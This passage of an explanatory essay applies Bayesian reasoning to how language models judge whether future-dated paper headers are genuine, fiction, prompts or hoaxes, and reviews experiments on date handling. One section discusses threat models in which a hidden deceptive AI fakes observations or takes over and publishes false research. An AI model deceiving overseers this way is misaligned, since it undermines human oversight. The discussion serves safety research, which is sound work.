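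In the last version, the paper makes the famous claim and contains a result that the predictor can check but nobody could have produced before the training cutoff. A novelist could include such a result only by extraordinary luck. A prompt is slightly more likely to contain it, because the user may have got it from somewhere else. A genuine paper doesn't always present its result in a form the predictor can check, so its likelihood is 0.5.

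Each hypothesis's new weight is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products for all six hypotheses. For a genuine human paper with a modest title, the product is 0.07 × 0.50 = 0.035 and the sum is 0.105, so the new weight is one third. For the last version, the product includes the likelihoods of both the claim and the result. The table gives each product, followed by the new weight.

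| Origin hypothesis | Modest title | Famous claim | Famous claim and checkable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 0.030 (28.6%) | 0.18 (61.1%) | 0.00000000018 (below 0.001%) |
| Prompt | 0.020 (19.0%) | 0.08 (27.2%) | 0.00000008 (0.03%) |
| Hoax or parody | 0.004 (3.8%) | 0.024 (8.2%) | 0.000000000024 (below 0.001%) |
| Honest error | 0.004 (3.8%) | 0.010 (3.4%) | 0.00000000001 (below 0.001%) |
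| Genuine human paper | 0.035 (33.3%) | 0.00007 (0.02%) | 0.000035 (11.5%) |
| AI-written paper | 0.012 (11.4%) | 0.0003 (0.10%) | 0.00027 (88.5%) |
| Total | 0.105 | 0.29437 | 0.00030508 |

With the modest title, a genuine human paper is the most likely single explanation. With the famous claim, that explanation is about 1,400 times less likely, because false authors make such claims far more often than sound authors do. A user who makes the title more ambitious, hoping to get better research, therefore makes the model much less likely to imitate someone who could do that research.

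The famous claim is evidence for fiction, but the checkable result is much stronger evidence against it. The claim is 300 times as likely in fiction as in a genuine human paper, while the result is 500 million times as likely in a genuine human paper as in fiction. Most of the probability that fiction loses goes to an AI author rather than a human one.

### Which numbers matter

Under a modest title, the genuine human paper leads so narrowly that fiction would be ahead if 6% of stories had such a title instead of 5%. The prior of 0.07 is also generous. In the earlier example with three dates, the odds were 100 to 1 against a header from 2050 being genuine. With a prior of 0.007, the genuine human paper gets a weight of under 5% and fiction gets 41%. If the model has learned that data collection ended on a strict date, the genuine human paper gets a weight of zero.

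After the famous claim, fiction's lead over a genuine paper is much more secure than its lead over a prompt. Even if every genuine paper made such a claim, the product for a genuine paper would be only 0.07, compared with 0.18 for fiction. With the likelihoods in the table, a genuine paper would draw level with fiction only if the predictor started out about 99.5% sure that the paper was genuine. A prompt would overtake fiction if headers like this one appeared in prompts more than three quarters as often as in fiction, instead of a third as often.

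After the checkable result, the AI leads the human mainly because of the assumption that AI-written papers solve famous problems ten times as often as genuine human ones. If the rates were equal, the human would lead by 56% to 44%. The AI's lead also depends on the likelihood of 0.9, which implies that nearly every AI-written paper with a famous claim contains a real result, even though weak chatbots can make such claims too. If fewer than about 12% of these papers contained the result, the human would again lead.

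A user could also supply a recent result, because people often use a model long after its training cutoff. For example, a user could paste a proof that a mathematician published last month under a header dated 2050 and give it to a model trained the year before. If one in 300 prompts with a famous claim contained a new result of this kind, the text would be about as likely to be a user's prompt as to have an AI author. The likelihood of one in a million therefore makes sense only for results that nobody could produce when the user wrote the prompt.

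### Hume, Price and the value of detail

Philosophers and mathematicians in the eighteenth century discussed a similar question about how good testimony must be to justify believing something very improbable. In "Of Miracles" (1748), David Hume argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous than the event.

Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, thought this was wrong. He had edited Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication in 1763 and had written about half of it himself. Stigler (2018) argues in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* that Price wanted to refute Hume, though he did so openly only in 1767. Earman reprints the main texts in this debate in *Hume's Abject Failure* and works out when each side is right.

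Price pointed out that people constantly believe improbable things on weak testimony. Newspapers mostly report unusual events. If a newspaper is right two times in three, about six of every nine unusual stories it prints are true, so it would be absurd to reject all nine because each event is rarer than a mistake by the newspaper. A lottery is a more extreme example. Any particular result is extremely improbable before the draw, but people believe it after one ordinary report.

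The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later put numbers on this. Someone draws one of 1,000 numbers, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that it was 79. A true report of 79 has probability 1/1000 × 9/10. A false one requires that another number came up, that the witness lied and that the witness happened to choose 79 from the 999 wrong numbers:

$$\frac{999}{1000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{999} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

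A true report of 79 is nine times as probable as a false one, so the probability that 79 came up is 90%. The low prior makes no difference because the chance of this exact false report is equally low.

Laplace then replaced the numbers with 999 black balls and one white one. The same witness announces that the ball was white. The prior is still one in 1,000, but every lie about a black ball now produces the report "white", so the probability that the ball was white is only one in 112. Earman concludes that Price was right about lotteries but wrong to apply the same rule to every kind of event.

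A motive to lie has a similar effect. If the witness has bet on 79 and would name it in one lie out of nine, the probability that 79 came up falls from 90% to 7.5%. Price noted that people readily believe a report that number 1500 came first in a lottery but hesitate over number 1, although the two are equally improbable. A win for number 1 makes a more surprising story, so people are more tempted to invent it.

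P versus NP is among the most attractive problems to pretend to have solved, so a claim to have solved it is like a report of number 1, or of the number on which the witness has bet. Laplace also considered a witness who announces the highest number in the urn and who chooses that number for half of their lies. With 1,000 numbers, the probability that the report is true is below 2%, and it keeps falling as the highest number rises. He used this against Pascal's argument that even weak evidence for an infinite reward should persuade people. A bigger promise is less likely to be true and more attractive to someone making it up, and the same applies to a textbook's claim to be definitive.

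A valid proof is more like a correct report of number 79. It is a very specific text that people who don't have the result would almost never produce by chance, so checkable detail can outweigh a prior as low as 0.02%. Detail that nobody can check doesn't have this effect. If Tamminen reports an accuracy of 83.17%, that exact figure is equally improbable in a genuine paper and in a story, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

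The predictor's check can be wrong, just as the witness's report of a white ball can. Suppose every paper with the famous claim offers some supposed result, and the predictor mistakenly accepts 1% of the bad ones. The products for fiction, prompts, hoaxes and errors then sum to 0.294 × 0.01 = 0.00294, almost ten times the 0.000305 for human and AI authors with a real result. Fiction is again the most likely explanation, at 55%, compared with 8% for the AI and 1% for the human.

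A second check can largely correct this. Earman discusses Charles Babbage's result that enough independent witnesses can overcome any prior above zero, however low, as long as each is more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't. If the second check also accepts 1% of bad results but makes its mistakes independently, only one bad result in 10,000 passes both, and the combined weight of the human and AI authors rises from 9% to 91%. The second check adds little if both use the same faulty statement of the problem.

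### Why the model rarely writes its way to a better author

Starting with a weak header and relying on the model's own text as evidence of a strong author doesn't help on average. In a single run, the model may write an excellent first page, which makes an excellent author more probable and the rest of the paper more likely to continue at that level.

Let $t$ be the text so far, $x$ the next passage and $h$ an origin hypothesis. If the model is an ideal mixture, it samples $x$ with probability $P(x \mid t)$ and then updates the weight of $h$ by Bayes' rule. The average new weight, over all the passages it might write, is

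$$\sum_x P(x \mid t)\, P(h \mid t, x) = \sum_x P(h \mid t)\, P(x \mid t, h) = P(h \mid t)$$

The first step uses Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible passages sum to one. The average new weight therefore equals the current one. Sampling provides no evidence about where the header came from, because the passage comes from the model's own distribution.

In the example, human and AI authors together have a weight of 0.13% after the famous claim. The probability that the model goes on to write the checkable result is 0.00030508 / 0.29437, or about one run in 965. In that run, the combined weight of human and AI authors rises to 99.97%. In the other 964 it drops to 0.02%, so the average across all runs is still 0.13%.

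Even one run in 965 is an optimistic estimate, because it is correct only if the model can produce the result whenever it imitates an author who could. A real model may be able to check a result it could never find, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

If the model recognises good work more reliably than it produces it, then on average its own writing lowers the weight it gives to a genuine human paper. Suppose that weight starts at one third, and that 90% of genuine papers but only 30% of the others have a careful first page. An ideal mixture would write a careful page in half of its runs. The weight would rise to 60% in those runs and fall to 6.7% in the rest, which averages to one third. Now suppose that the model writes a careful page only 50% of the time, not 90%, when it imitates a genuine author. It then writes one in 37% of all runs, and the average weight falls to 26%. The next page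 can lower it further.

A weak first page makes the model likely to continue as a weak author. Suppose the first page after the modest title is vague, as it would be in 80% of stories but only 10% of genuine human papers. The odds then shift from 35:30 in favour of a genuine human paper to about 7:1 in favour of fiction, so the next page is likely to be vague too. A brilliant proof on page two would still reverse the odds, but a model imitating a storyteller is very unlikely to write one. Deleting the page and starting again is more likely to work than letting the model continue.

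The equation limits only what the model can achieve on its own. A user supplies outside information by adding a proof from elsewhere, or by checking the output and keeping only successful runs. With a success rate of one in 965, about 670 runs give an even chance of at least one success.

But selecting for success also selects for AI authors, who account for 88.5% of the weight in the successful runs. Hubinger and colleagues discuss the danger of many parallel runs. If each run independently has a probability $p$ of imitating a deceptive AI, a user can expect the first such imitation after about $1/p$ runs. The risk grows more slowly if the runs are correlated. For instance, if the model is certain whether deceptive AIs would write such papers and only the user is in doubt, then either all the runs are dangerous or none are, and extra runs add no risk.

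### An AI that may already exist

The table assumes that an AI author, like any other author, must have a real result before the paper can contain one. A powerful AI that already exists and hides its influence would be different, because it might be able to fake any observation the user puts in the prompt.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that this makes a prompt unsafe below a certain probability. A user can make future AIs less likely by conditioning on, for example, the destruction of chip factories, but this doesn't rule out an AI that already exists and faked the reports of that destruction. If the user conditions on something less probable than the existence of such an AI, the AI becomes the better explanation, and the model should mostly predict what that AI would write. The researchers think that by the time anyone has built a model powerful enough to be useful, the model may consider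 it quite probable that such an AI exists, if only because it is uncertain what other laboratories are doing.

The argument can be written in terms of odds. Let $m$ be the prior probability of a hidden AI, $p$ the probability that it would bring about the observation, and $x$ the probability of the observation if there is no such AI. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{hidden AI} \mid \text{observation})}{P(\text{no hidden AI} \mid \text{observation})} = \frac{m}{1-m} \times \frac{p}{x}$$

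james.lucassen and evhub (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, assume that $p$ is about one. If $m$ is one in 1,000, an observation with a natural probability of 10% raises the chance of a hidden AI only to about 1%. If the observation has a probability of one in 1,000, the chance is 50%, and for one in a million it is 99.9%.

They turn this into a rule for deciding whether to use the model. A user should never condition on anything with a probability below the prior odds of a hidden AI multiplied by the odds that some other plan would succeed. If those are 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 1, the limit is one in 1,000. Below that, a single use of the model is riskier than the whole alternative plan. They add that users probably don't need to go near the limit.

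The assumption about $p$ is demanding because the AI has to want to influence users in worlds where it doesn't exist, anticipate which observations they will use, and arrange for those observations to occur. In the comments on the post, Jermyn objects that $p$ could be much lower than one if the AI has to guess the observation. The ratio $p/x$ could then be below one, which would make a hidden AI less likely. He suggests that users choose at random among ten equally useful conditions, so that the AI has at most a one in ten chance of guessing correctly.

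Lucassen replies that randomising gains less than it seems to. Suppose four useful conditions are mutually exclusive and each has a natural probability of one in eight. A hidden AI would guess the user's choice a quarter of the time, which is twice its natural probability, so the odds of a hidden AI double. But conditioning on "one of these four things happens", which has a probability of one half, would also double the odds. If each condition had a probability of one quarter, the odds wouldn't change, but one of the four would have happened anyway, so the user would gain nothing. Jermyn accepts this and concludes that users should choose the least specific condition that achieves their aim. Because his example is so simple, Lucassen still wants a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomising.

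### A world where research is further along

The value of $x$ is also open to dispute. It has to include every explanation that doesn't involve a hidden AI, so it can't be estimated only from how likely the actual world is to produce a full solution to alignment this year. Some of these explanations are less strange than a solution appearing from nowhere. Hubinger and colleagues mention one, a present in which alignment research as a whole is further along. This possibility would keep the probability of the observation above a certain level, and so limit how strange the model's explanations become.

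Suppose the model gives a probability of one in 1,000 to a present in which research is decades ahead, and the paper has a 10% chance of appearing in such a world. Then $x$ is at least one in 10,000, even if the paper has only a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in the world as people know it. The advanced world is still 100 times as likely as a hidden AI if the AI has a prior probability of one in a million, but if that prior is 1%, the AI is about 100 times as likely. The reply therefore raises the limit on what a user can ask for but doesn't remove it.

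This reply works better for some prompts than for others. A model trained on thousands of current papers has strong evidence that research today isn't decades ahead, so it may give the possibility that it is a much lower probability than one in 1,000. A paper dated 2050 doesn't require the model to change its beliefs about today's research, because 25 years of ordinary progress could bring research that far. But the model has to accept the date, and a later date leaves more time for a new AI to appear.

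Fiction and prompts also contribute to $x$, so the argument is much weaker for claims than for results. Suppose a hidden AI that could match any text has a weight of one in 10,000 once the predictor has read the date. After the famous claim alone, the other hypotheses total 0.294, so the hidden AI remains very unlikely. After the checkable result, they total only 0.000305, and the hidden AI has about 25% of the total weight. The lower limit therefore matters only when the text contains something that ordinary storytellers couldn't have written.

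Commenters on *Conditioning Generative Models* disagreed about which strange explanation a model would rate as most likely. One worried about conditioning on a world where nobody runs simulations. A powerful religion that distrusts computers could explain such a world, but the commenter thought it more likely that a deceptive AI had taken over and was arranging events so that someone would simulate it. Someone replied that a model's prior comes from its training data, and that it wasn't clear why this data would make an AI directing strange events more likely than humans simply doing something strange. Nobody has measured which is more likely under a model's prior, but the commenter's caution makes sense because the user doesn't know $m$ or $x$, and a mistake about either could be very harmful.

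Using one run's output as the starting point for the next makes the problem worse. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a year's worth of research appearing overnight is less likely than the same research appearing over a year. If each step has a probability of one in 100, three steps have a probability of one in a million. At some point the model's most probable explanation would be that a predictive model like itself had produced the research. The improbability would then stop growing, but the model might not give a high probability to the other predictor being safe.

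### Counting improbability in bits

The alignment researcher who doubted that prompts could reach other worlds measures the difficulty in bits. Selecting an outcome with probability $x$ takes $-\log_2 x$ bits. If a model assigns a 1 in 32 probability to humanity avoiding an AI takeover, a user who wants text from a world that avoids it has to supply five bits. If the probability is one in a million, the user needs about 20.

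The researcher argues that imitating humans can safely supply only a few bits, so it helps only if people were already fairly close to succeeding. When 20 bits are needed, the worlds without a takeover are mostly ones in which something bizarre happened, such as an asteroid strike that left nobody to write papers. Very few contain researchers working undisturbed for decades, so the user has to specify much more than the absence of a takeover. The model also has to generalise further from its training data when more bits are needed.

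Jermyn answers that an improbable world isn't necessarily suspicious. In his example, each day has an even chance of rain. Any exact record of 20 days then has a probability of about one in a million (20 bits), but it gives no reason to suspect an AI. A hidden AI with no interest in the weather would be just as unlikely to produce that record, so $p$ equals $x$ and the odds stay the same. The record is like number 1500 in Price's lottery.

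A useful record is harder to get without also raising the chance that an AI arranged it. Jermyn imagines weather that affects turnout in key districts, so that voters elect politicians who regulate AI strictly, which would make a dangerous AI less likely later on. But this record is like a lottery number that somebody has bet on, because an AI that wanted the user to trust this world would have a reason to arrange it. Lucassen's argument about randomising also applies to counting the bits. If 1,000 different weather patterns would all have the same political effect, the relevant probability is that of getting any of them, which may be far higher than one in a million.

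The number of bits in the description is therefore a poor measure of danger, which depends on the ratio $p/x$. That ratio depends on how rare the benefit is and who would want to fake it. The researcher's warning still applies to a full solution to alignment, since few natural histories lead to one soon and a deceptive AI would have an obvious reason to publish a false one.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking for no more than the model can deliver. They propose listing prompts in order of decreasing probability, measuring how the quality of the output changes, and stopping when it no longer improves. Beyond that point, a more ambitious prompt makes an AI author more likely without producing better research. For example, if a model can't settle P versus NP, putting that claim in the title won't improve the paper, and the user would do better to keep Tamminen's modest title.

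## What tests on real models show

Nobody seems to have given a model paper headers dated decades ahead and measured how much probability it assigns to each possible origin. Existing experiments cover parts of the question, mostly with assistants instead of base models.

### Early tests on GPT-3.5

In early 2023, Hubinger and colleagues gave the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned with human feedback, and had it pick the most probable next word each time. The resulting article began by saying that there is unfortunately no single solution, then gave general advice about defining an AI system's goals. Next, they added "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, which published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. This time, the introduction said that the report presented a full solution and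 outlined what it would cover.

The first article resembles what people now post under such titles, so the model was apparently not predicting a genuine solution. When the title included ARC's name, the model produced an introduction whose author claims to have a solution. But a sound report, an honest error and a hoax could all begin that way, so the test doesn't show which of them the model was predicting. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the text was the model's best attempt at a solution.

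They did not pick these examples from a larger set, but each is a single run on a fine-tuned model. They also tried the base model davinci, which mostly repeated itself or recited memorised text at this setting. It too seemed to assign a low probability to a solution under such a title.

Their original example, which is closer to the Tamminen header, added a future date to the title instead of ARC's name. They removed it after further tests convinced them that the effect wasn't clearly real.

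Those further tests included asking text-davinci-002, another fine-tuned version, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when the text had no obvious clue to its period. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also missed clear signs of a false date, accepting a report of Democratic success in the midterm elections dated to years without midterms, and a report of snow in New York dated July.

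An article can have only one true date, so the model was right to reject the copy dated 2050 and wrong to accept the one dated 2100. It could have rejected the 2050 copy because it took all text from the future to be fake, or because this article didn't fit that year. The second explanation is less likely because the model was poor at noticing mismatches such as snow in July. Even so, "inauthentic" could mean fiction, a hoax or a misprinted date, so the test can at most separate genuine text from everything else.

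### Assistants that dispute the date

More recent assistants have rejected real text from after their cutoff. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Its training data ended in 2024, and it would not accept that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles and images from 2025, it replied that they were fabricated and accused him of trying to trick it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. It accepted the date only once it could access current information online, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

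Gemini 3 treated a hoax as more likely than genuine text from less than a year after its training data ended. Its different response to the search results makes some sense. Karpathy supplied the articles himself, so showing it more of them added little evidence, whereas the search results came from a source he didn't control.

The same model has also treated genuine text as fiction. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a writer who asked the model to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. A summary of the model's reasoning showed that it treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It then edited the text normally, so a user who saw only the edits might never have noticed the mistake. A commenter on another post, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, reported often seeing similar reasoning. Someone else suggested this might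 be a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text the model reads.

ChatGPT made a similar mistake in January 2026, after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. *Wired* asked free versions of several chatbots the same question about the event. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. It suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media might have confused the user. ChatGPT thus attributed the claim to an honest error by the user and perhaps a hoax by somebody else. According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Perplexity also got the event wrong, but Claude and Google's chatbot did not.

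That difference may come more from web search than from the models' predictions. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) notes that chatbots can look up the news but may not be optimised to do so.

These models explained the text as a hoax, as fiction or as an honest error, but each time they assumed that the present was no later than the end of their training data. That assumption is reasonable for a predictor of the training data but badly calibrated for an assistant. Gemini 3's training data ended in 2024 and the model was released in November 2025, so every public conversation with it took place at least ten months after its data ended.

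The cases are weak evidence about base models. Each involves only a few conversations, and people share them because they are funny or alarming, so they don't show how often the mistake happens. Developers also train assistants to question false premises, which could make an assistant dispute a date that the base model would have accepted.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can check the predictions of a model trained only on old text because they know what happened later. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present talkie-1930, the largest such model they know of. It has 13 billion parameters, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and comes in base and chat versions.

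Levine and colleagues gave the base model nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". They measured the model's surprise in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Surprise rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

This measures how well the model predicts events and the vocabulary used to describe them, not whether it would treat a text dated 1955 as genuine. The model would give a description of a space launch a low probability in a real newspaper and perhaps a higher one in a story, but the experiment included no stories. It also had no invented events for comparison. If the model gave real events from 1955 no higher probability than invented ones with similar wording, it would have no useful forecast for that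 year, even if the average surprise were low.

The chat version can discuss later dates, but its answers are poor forecasts. When asked about 2026, it described iron railways across Europe and steamships that take ten days from London to New York, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. The steamship prediction was out of date even in 1930, when the fastest liners crossed the Atlantic in about five days. The model also described a second world war as unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it warned of continuing hostility in Europe.

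The forecast may be old-fashioned partly because the chat version doesn't consistently treat any one year as the present. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Benjamin Breen reports that when he asked 100 instances what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. Asked who was president of the United States, the model sometimes named Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930, and once named James Buchanan and predicted that Abraham Lincoln would succeed him.

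Breen thinks the fine-tuning shaped this character. The developers wanted to avoid modern chat data, so they started with examples drawn from old books with a regular structure, such as an etiquette manual from 1859. He says the base model has good knowledge of the 1920s. If he is right, fine-tuning can shift a model's apparent present date by decades, and asking an assistant for the date is a poor way to find out what its base model predicts. David Duvenaud, one of the developers, says the model can't work out its own cutoff, according to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*.

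Text from after 1930 also got into the training data, because some documents had the wrong date and some old books had modern introductions or footnotes. As a result, Talkie has some information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations, which makes its forecasts look better than they are. The leaked text could also affect how Talkie treats later dates, because a model trained on a few genuine documents from the 1940s is less likely to learn a strict end date of 1930.

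### Writing as of a stated year

Another approach is to give a modern model a past date and check whether the date changes what it writes. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions compiled from 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question comes with a description of its context, much as a paper comes with a header. One example comes from a 1922 history of education in India by Baman Das Basu, a physician and nationalist. The question is how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education there. Basu's answer is that Indians led the way and had founded a college long before Macaulay wrote about the subject. One of the wrong answers, taken from an 1882 colonial government report, credits Macaulay.

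For models whose probabilities are available, Underwood and colleagues compared the probability of the real answer with those of three to seven wrong answers. This table gives the percentage of questions for which the real answer had the highest probability. Cloze questions ask for missing text, and generation questions ask for a short passage that fits the context.

| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge and inference |
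|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie-1930, chat | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
| Same design as Talkie, trained on web text, base | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |

With one real answer and three to seven wrong ones, guessing would succeed between 13% and 25% of the time. Qwen's scores for cloze and generation are below this range. Underwood and colleagues explain that these answers are long enough for style to affect their probability, so a model trained on modern text may assign a higher probability to a modern answer than to an authentic one. Supplying a date and an author was not enough to overcome this bias, although these models' training data probably contained plenty of genuine text from the period. There is no genuine text from 2050, so a header with that date should have even less effect.

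Language models wrote some of the wrong answers, which may have made the tested models more likely to choose them. Underwood and colleagues warn of this for the particular models that wrote the answers, and other modern models may also predict such prose easily. The low scores therefore don't prove that the models didn't use the date.

Current assistants do much better when they can write their own answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0 on cloze questions and 96.1 on knowledge and inference. On generation it scored 71.4, while GPT-4o from 2024 scored 26.0. A real answer would score about 90 on the hardest questions. A program that estimates when a text was written dated Astra's answers with an average error of only four years.

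The context clearly affects these assistants' answers. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 questions with the wrong contexts, its scores fell by about 6 points on cloze questions, 7 on knowledge and 14 on generation.

But the writing still reads as an imitation. Astra's answers scored 23.7 for human authenticity, on a scale where authentic period prose would score about 100. Models exaggerated the features that differ most from modern writing, giving characters "thee" and "thou" where people of the time would have said "you", and making women too pious. The fiction hypothesis predicts these mistakes, since a historical novelist can make them too. But we would also expect them from a model that treats the context as real and lacks the skill to write convincingly, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two hypotheses.

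In a further experiment, Underwood and colleagues took model-written answers that scored below half the maximum and asked the model that had written each one to choose between it and the real answer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, chose the real one 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports the earlier assumption that models recognise good text more reliably than they write it.

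A difference of a few years may not change the output. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, Wilkens (2026) had GPT-5 write 1,400 opening chapters of novels that might win a literary prize. For 1,200 of them, the prompt told the model to write as if it were in a particular year between 2005 and 2016. The other 200 had no such instruction.

Wilkens represented each chapter as a list of numbers that captures aspects of its content and style, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity was 0.580 between two dated chapters, 0.581 between two undated chapters, and 0.580 between a dated and an undated chapter. The differences were not statistically significant.

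However, the model had little to imitate, because Wilkens made the same comparison for human prize-winning novels from before and after 2011 and found almost no change. The undated prompts also contained a hint about the period, because every prompt included a short biography of an invented author, written as if in 2010. The measure could detect other kinds of context, since chapters by the same invented author had an average similarity of 0.71. An instruction to write as of a given year therefore had much less effect than a description of the author.

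In both studies, the assistants were following an explicit request. Wilkens asked for fiction, so his experiment tests only whether a date affects the text and can't distinguish between hypotheses about who wrote it. The results are consistent with the earlier finding that assistants often repeat a stated year without changing their verb tenses to match. A date strongly affects style when a century of real text shows how style changed, but for dates after the training cutoff, the model has to extrapolate.

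### Forecasting the content of later papers

A model that accepted the date would still have to guess what the paper contains. Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PreScience* with about 98,000 AI papers posted between October 2023 and September 2025, using the second year as the test set. They gave assistants the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers that most influenced a new one, and asked for the new paper's title and abstract. GPT-5 rated how closely each attempt matched the real paper on a scale from 1 to 10. These ratings agreed with experts' rankings about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

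| Source of the title and abstract | Average score |
|---|---|
| A random paper from the same category | 1.27 |
| OLMo 3 7B, fine-tuned for the task | 4.03 |
| One of the influential papers, unchanged | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o | 4.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.04 |
| GPT-5 | 5.64 |
| GPT-5 with tools to search earlier papers | 5.86 |
| A paraphrase of the real paper | 10.00 |

Copying one of the earlier papers scores 4.31. GPT-5 closes about 23% of the gap between that score and the score for a paraphrase of the real paper, or 27% with search tools. The small fine-tuned model scores worse than copying. GPT-5 rated its own output, though Ajith and colleagues found similar rankings with other judges.

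Some individual forecasts were very close. A paper from September 2025 proposed finding a direction in a model's internal states that indicates whether a question can be answered. GPT-5 with search tools generated almost the same idea and scored 9. But the list of influential papers it was given made this much easier, because the list included work on unanswerable questions and on similar directions for true and false statements. The Tamminen header contains no such list.

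Ajith and colleagues also varied the information they supplied. Adding the authors' earlier papers raised GPT-5's score slightly, from 5.64 to 5.72, so a header with a real researcher's name might help a little more than one with an invented name. Adding the paper's actual first-year citation count lowered the score to 5.37, meaning the model's output was further from the real content. The experiment did not specifically test boasts, but it doesn't support the idea that describing a paper as important helps a model write it.

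They then extended the forecast over a year. A set of programs chose authors and influences for each day's papers, GPT-5 wrote the titles and abstracts, and these became part of the literature for the following days. The invented papers were less varied than real ones and grew increasingly like earlier invented papers, but their average difference from the real literature that existed at the start stayed about the same. If a model had to imagine 25 years of research to write Tamminen's paper, each stage would build on invented work in the same way.

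These results don't favor any hypothesis about who wrote the paper over another, because the assistants were openly asked for a prediction. Like Li and Flanigan's experiment with language-processing abstracts, they measure what a model could write if it accepted a later date.

### A test that could decide

A better test would give a base model with a known cutoff the headers of real papers published after that date. For each header, researchers would measure the probability the model assigns to several continuations, as Underwood and colleagues did for historical texts.

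| Continuation | Hypothesis it represents |
|---|---|
| The opening of the real paper | Genuine paper |
| A story that begins with the header | Fiction |
| A parody, or a fake paper meant to convince | Hoax or parody |
| More instructions to a model, or a chatbot's reply | Prompt |

People should write the last three after the model's training cutoff, so that it can't have seen them. Language models should not write them, because their prose might be too easy for other models to predict.

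The raw probabilities would be misleading. A real paper may contain a result that the model couldn't predict, which gives its exact text a low probability even if the model treats the header as almost certainly genuine. A story in simple language could be much easier to predict.

One solution is to use every header twice, once with its real date and once with a date before the cutoff, and measure how much the later date changes the probability of each continuation $x_k$:

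$$S_k = \log_2 P(x_k \mid \text{later date}) - \log_2 P(x_k \mid \text{earlier date})$$

Suppose that continuation $x_k$ is plausible only under its own hypothesis, whose weight is $w_k$. Its probability is then approximately $w_k$ times its probability under that hypothesis. If the date affects only the weight, the other factor cancels:

$$S_k \approx \log_2 \frac{w_k \text{ with the later date}}{w_k \text{ with the earlier date}}$$

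The difference $S_{\text{story}} - S_{\text{paper}}$ is therefore the change in the log odds of fiction against a genuine paper, measured in bits. For example, suppose the later date changes the log probability of the real opening from −900 to −903 bits and that of the story from −1,100 to −1,096 bits. The real opening is still far more probable, but the difference is 4 − (−3) = 7 bits, so the later date multiplies the odds of fiction by $2^7 = 128$. If the odds were 1,000 to 1 against fiction with the earlier date, they are now about 8 to 1 against.

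Those starting odds have to come from elsewhere. Researchers could count how often such headers open stories in a public training corpus. They could also have the model continue each header many times and ask readers who don't see the date to sort the continuations into papers, stories, parodies and prompts. Researchers could check each estimate against the other, because the formula's assumptions are only approximately true.

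The real opening must not mention the year or cite later work, because either would make it fit the earlier date badly regardless of its origin. Single headers would also give very noisy results. If the difference had a standard deviation of 20 bits across headers, averaging over 400 headers would reduce the standard error to one bit.

This part of the test can't separate a genuine later paper from an ordinary article set in a counterfactual present, because both have the format of a paper. To tell them apart, researchers could compare two versions of a passage, one that assumes a trend visible before the cutoff has continued and one that describes the world as it was at the cutoff. If a model treats the later date as real, that date should make the first version more likely relative to the second. A story could also assume that the trend continued, so this comparison is useful only for headers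 that the model mostly continues as papers.

Distinguishing sound papers from those with honest errors requires another comparison. Researchers could take a proof published after the model's training cutoff, write a second version with a subtle mistake in one step, and measure the probability the model gives to the correct and mistaken steps under a modest title and under one that makes a famous claim. If the famous claim raises the probability of the mistake, the model is using the claim as evidence of a worse author. The proof must be identical under both titles up to that step, so that the model's mathematical ability can't explain the difference.

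Researchers should also run the test on fine-tuned versions of the same model, with and without chat-format markers. This would show whether assistants dispute dates because of fine-tuning or because the base model already treats later text as probably fake.

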